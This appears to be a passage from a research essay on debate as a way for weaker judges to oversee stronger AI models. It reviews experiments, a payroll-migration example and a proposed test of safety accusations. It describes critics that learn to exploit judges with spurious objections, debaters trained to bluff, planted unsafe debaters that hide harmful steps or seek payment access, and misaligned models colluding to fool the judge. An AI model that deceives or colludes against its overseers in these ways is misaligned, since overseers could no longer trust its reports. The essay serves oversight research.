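In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested judges without training any models. One model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second model, the critic, chose whether to agree with the answer. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. They tried five pairings of debater and judge, and compared debate with consultancy, in which the first model defended its own answer.

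Debate helped in three pairings, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the gain came from judges approving wrong answers less often, by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. They rejected hardly any more of the right ones. In the other two pairings, debate made no measurable difference.

In the successful pairings, unlike the others, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. Reviewers who read samples of the transcripts found that the judges in these pairings had done their own checking in 88–100% of their correct verdicts in consultancies and debates with rebuttals. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge checked in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one, because it had started to summarise the critic's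 disagreement as testimony. There were only five pairings, and the same two failed both conditions, so it isn't possible to tell which condition mattered more.

The payroll manager can't check a claim about Bob's aims, so she has to treat it as testimony however careful she is. Checking only part of a case can also mislead her. Suppose she has time for one phone call and uses it to confirm Bob's true claim that forty other companies use the new database. If she then trusts him more about the deadline, the call has misled her, because the fact she confirmed had no bearing on the deadline. A debater who knows that the judge will check one or two claims has reason to make plenty of true ones.

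Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals made almost no difference. In the successful pairings, judges who had read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who had read the whole debate in 94–99% of cases. This seems to conflict with the experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where Alice's reply helped. One likely reason is that nobody had trained the critics in the Elasky experiment to win. When they made mistakes, they mostly approved wrong answers instead of inventing objections. A reply helps more when the other side bluffs, as Bob learned to do in training. An experiment on safety accusations that uses untrained debaters could therefore make them look more honest than they would be after training.

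### Persuasion with and without an opponent

Carro and colleagues had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue before human and AI judges. Each copy defended one of two statements about a topic such as supersonic aircraft, in three turns of up to 100 words. In the consultancy version, only one copy argued, and the judge could question it. The experiment had five versions and 507 participants, about half of whom began with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

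The table gives the percentage of judges who chose the true statement before and after hearing the arguments. The AI judges in the table had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Format | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% |
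| Gemma-3-4b | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read a debate ended about nine points ahead of those who talked to a consultant. The debate group's 16-point rise makes the advantage look larger because that group started lower. Results for AI judges depended on the model. Sonnet's drop after debates could be chance, but Gemma's is unlikely to be. Gemma had some knowledge of the topics beforehand and did no better than guessing afterward.

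Making a consultant more persuasive doesn't by itself make the judge more accurate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a consultant is wrong half the time, and the judge accepts 80% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge is then correct 60% of the time. If the consultant becomes more persuasive, and the judge now accepts 95% of the right answers and 85% of the wrong ones, accuracy falls to 55%, although the judge feels surer than before. When two opponents both become more persuasive, much of the effect cancels out, and the judge becomes more accurate if the true side has stronger arguments available.

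The experiments fit this account. Elasky and colleagues found that consultancy made judges more willing to approve an answer, whether it was right or wrong. On the programming problems, adding a second, independent consultant didn't close the gap with debate, because it added more advocacy but no one to challenge it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in an earlier experiment with human consultants, judges made many of their errors because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. An opponent would have had a reason to reveal that evidence.

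A safety accusation can turn a debate into something close to a consultancy, leaving the judge with one advocate and no useful critic on that point. If Alice makes the accusation in her last statement, Bob can't answer. If she makes it earlier but gives no evidence, he can only deny it, which an unsafe Bob would also do.

The judge's prior beliefs also matter. When Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or a false general belief, debates tended to strengthen whichever belief it held. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% with the false one. Rahman and colleagues (2025) had already divided human and AI judges into those with mainstream beliefs and those with sceptical ones to study how prior beliefs affect debate. If the payroll manager behaved like Sonnet and already distrusted one of the debaters, hearing both sides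 of an accusation might only strengthen her distrust.

A developer might use several judges instead of one, which has worked with human judges. When Carro and colleagues combined people's verdicts and gave more weight to the confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Confidence was some guide to accuracy, since people who were at least 75% confident after a debate were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

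It worked less well for AI judges that talked to each other. In panels of three copies of one model, a judge that alone held the right view gave it up in 25.8% of cases, and a judge that alone held the wrong view corrected it in only 17.7%. But in panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, judges in the minority corrected a wrong view in 27.8% of cases and gave up a right one in only 11.1%. So if a developer asks several copies of one model whether Bob is unsafe, their agreement may mean only that most of them started with the same opinion.

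### Earlier experiments

The first experiments with language models mostly used a reading task, and the FAR.AI talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes the usual version. The debaters have read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words that the judge has not read. Each debater defends one of two answers to a question about the story and can show the judge certified quotations, which prove that the quoted words are in the text.

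Early studies with one or two short turns per side found no significant benefit from debate. Michael and colleagues (2023) had skilled people debate over several rounds, and judges did better than with a single consultant. According to Kenton and colleagues' summary, that study found no such benefit when GPT-4 debated. Khan and colleagues (2024) got good results with AI debaters, and their judges became more accurate when the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton had also led an earlier study, in 2024, that went beyond texts hidden from the judge to tasks such as mathematics and programming. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

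These differences suggest that debate helped partly because debaters could quote the story to the judge. A judge who hasn't read the story gains a lot from a debater who can show her the right sentence, as Alice does when she opens step 112 for the manager. If the judge already has the whole text, a debater has to help her understand it, which is harder. Debaters also have no certified quotation that shows an opponent's aims.

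Later experiments trained models to debate. Anthropic's first attempt, described in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, produced no significant increase in judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first such increase, on the same kind of story questions. Models in that study had to defend a wrong answer half the time. The 2026 experiments by Kenton and Elasky and their colleagues dropped this requirement and let the first debater give its own answer. This makes the comparison with consultancy fairer, because debate outperforms consultancy too easily when the consultant must defend an answer it wouldn't choose.

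Training doesn't always keep the judge reliable. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with those of a concurrent project on easier mathematics problems, in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Guan and Hou, in *When Debate Fails*, used reinforcement learning to test a newer protocol, prover-estimator debate, on reasoning tasks with long texts and checkable answers. They present their work as a study of misaligned incentives.

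### An experiment on safety accusations

A direct test would have to create known differences in safety between the debaters and then measure whether accusations help the judge find them. This design is hypothetical, though most of its parts come from the experiments above.

1. Two debaters propose plans for a task such as the payroll migration. The researchers run every plan on a test database first, so they know which one is better and whether it does any hidden damage.
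2. In some debates, one debater is unsafe in a known way. It may have hidden a harmful step, have orders to invent facts, or have learned in earlier training to seek access to the payments. In other debates, both debaters are safe. The unsafe debater must have the better plan about half the time, or judges could score well by simply rejecting whoever seems unsafe.
3. After the opening statements, the researchers continue each debate twice. In one arm the debaters may accuse each other of anything. In the other, the rules bar claims about the opponent's honesty, aims or safety. Alice may point to step 112 in both arms, since that is a claim about the plan.
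4. The judge answers two separate questions: which plan is better, and how likely it is that each debater is unsafe.

Asking both questions matters because accusations could improve judges' answers to one and worsen their answers to the other. In an invented example, judges pick the better plan 80% of the time when accusations are barred and 75% of the time when they are allowed. Allowing accusations raises the share of unsafe debaters they identify from 35% to 60%, but it also raises the share of safe debaters they wrongly condemn from 5% to 20%. If only one debater in ten is unsafe once the system is in use, the share of condemned debaters who really are unsafe falls from 44% to 25%. A researcher who reported only the number of unsafe debaters caught would miss both the drop in accuracy about plans and the rise in wrongful condemnations.

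The experiment would need about 1,100 debates per arm to reliably detect a drop from 80% to 75%, if each arm used separate debates. Continuing the same debates in both arms would reduce this number. AI judges could handle it cheaply, but a version with people would probably need more participants than the 507 in the study by Carro and colleagues.

The researchers should also repeat the measurement during training. Untrained debaters may accuse mostly when they have noticed something, and the judge would then be right to listen. If training teaches them to accuse safe and unsafe opponents equally often, the accusations will no longer indicate which opponents are unsafe, and a test run before training wouldn't detect this change. The planted differences could also disappear, as the deceptive Alice's did, so the researchers would have to keep testing the debaters' behaviour outside the debates.

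Some of the debates should have two unsafe debaters. Kenton and colleagues warn that already misaligned models could easily collude to fool the judge, and they rely on starting with models that aren't misaligned enough to do so. If that assumption fails, the sign may be that neither debater makes an accusation it could have made. The researchers can count these missing accusations only because they know what they planted.
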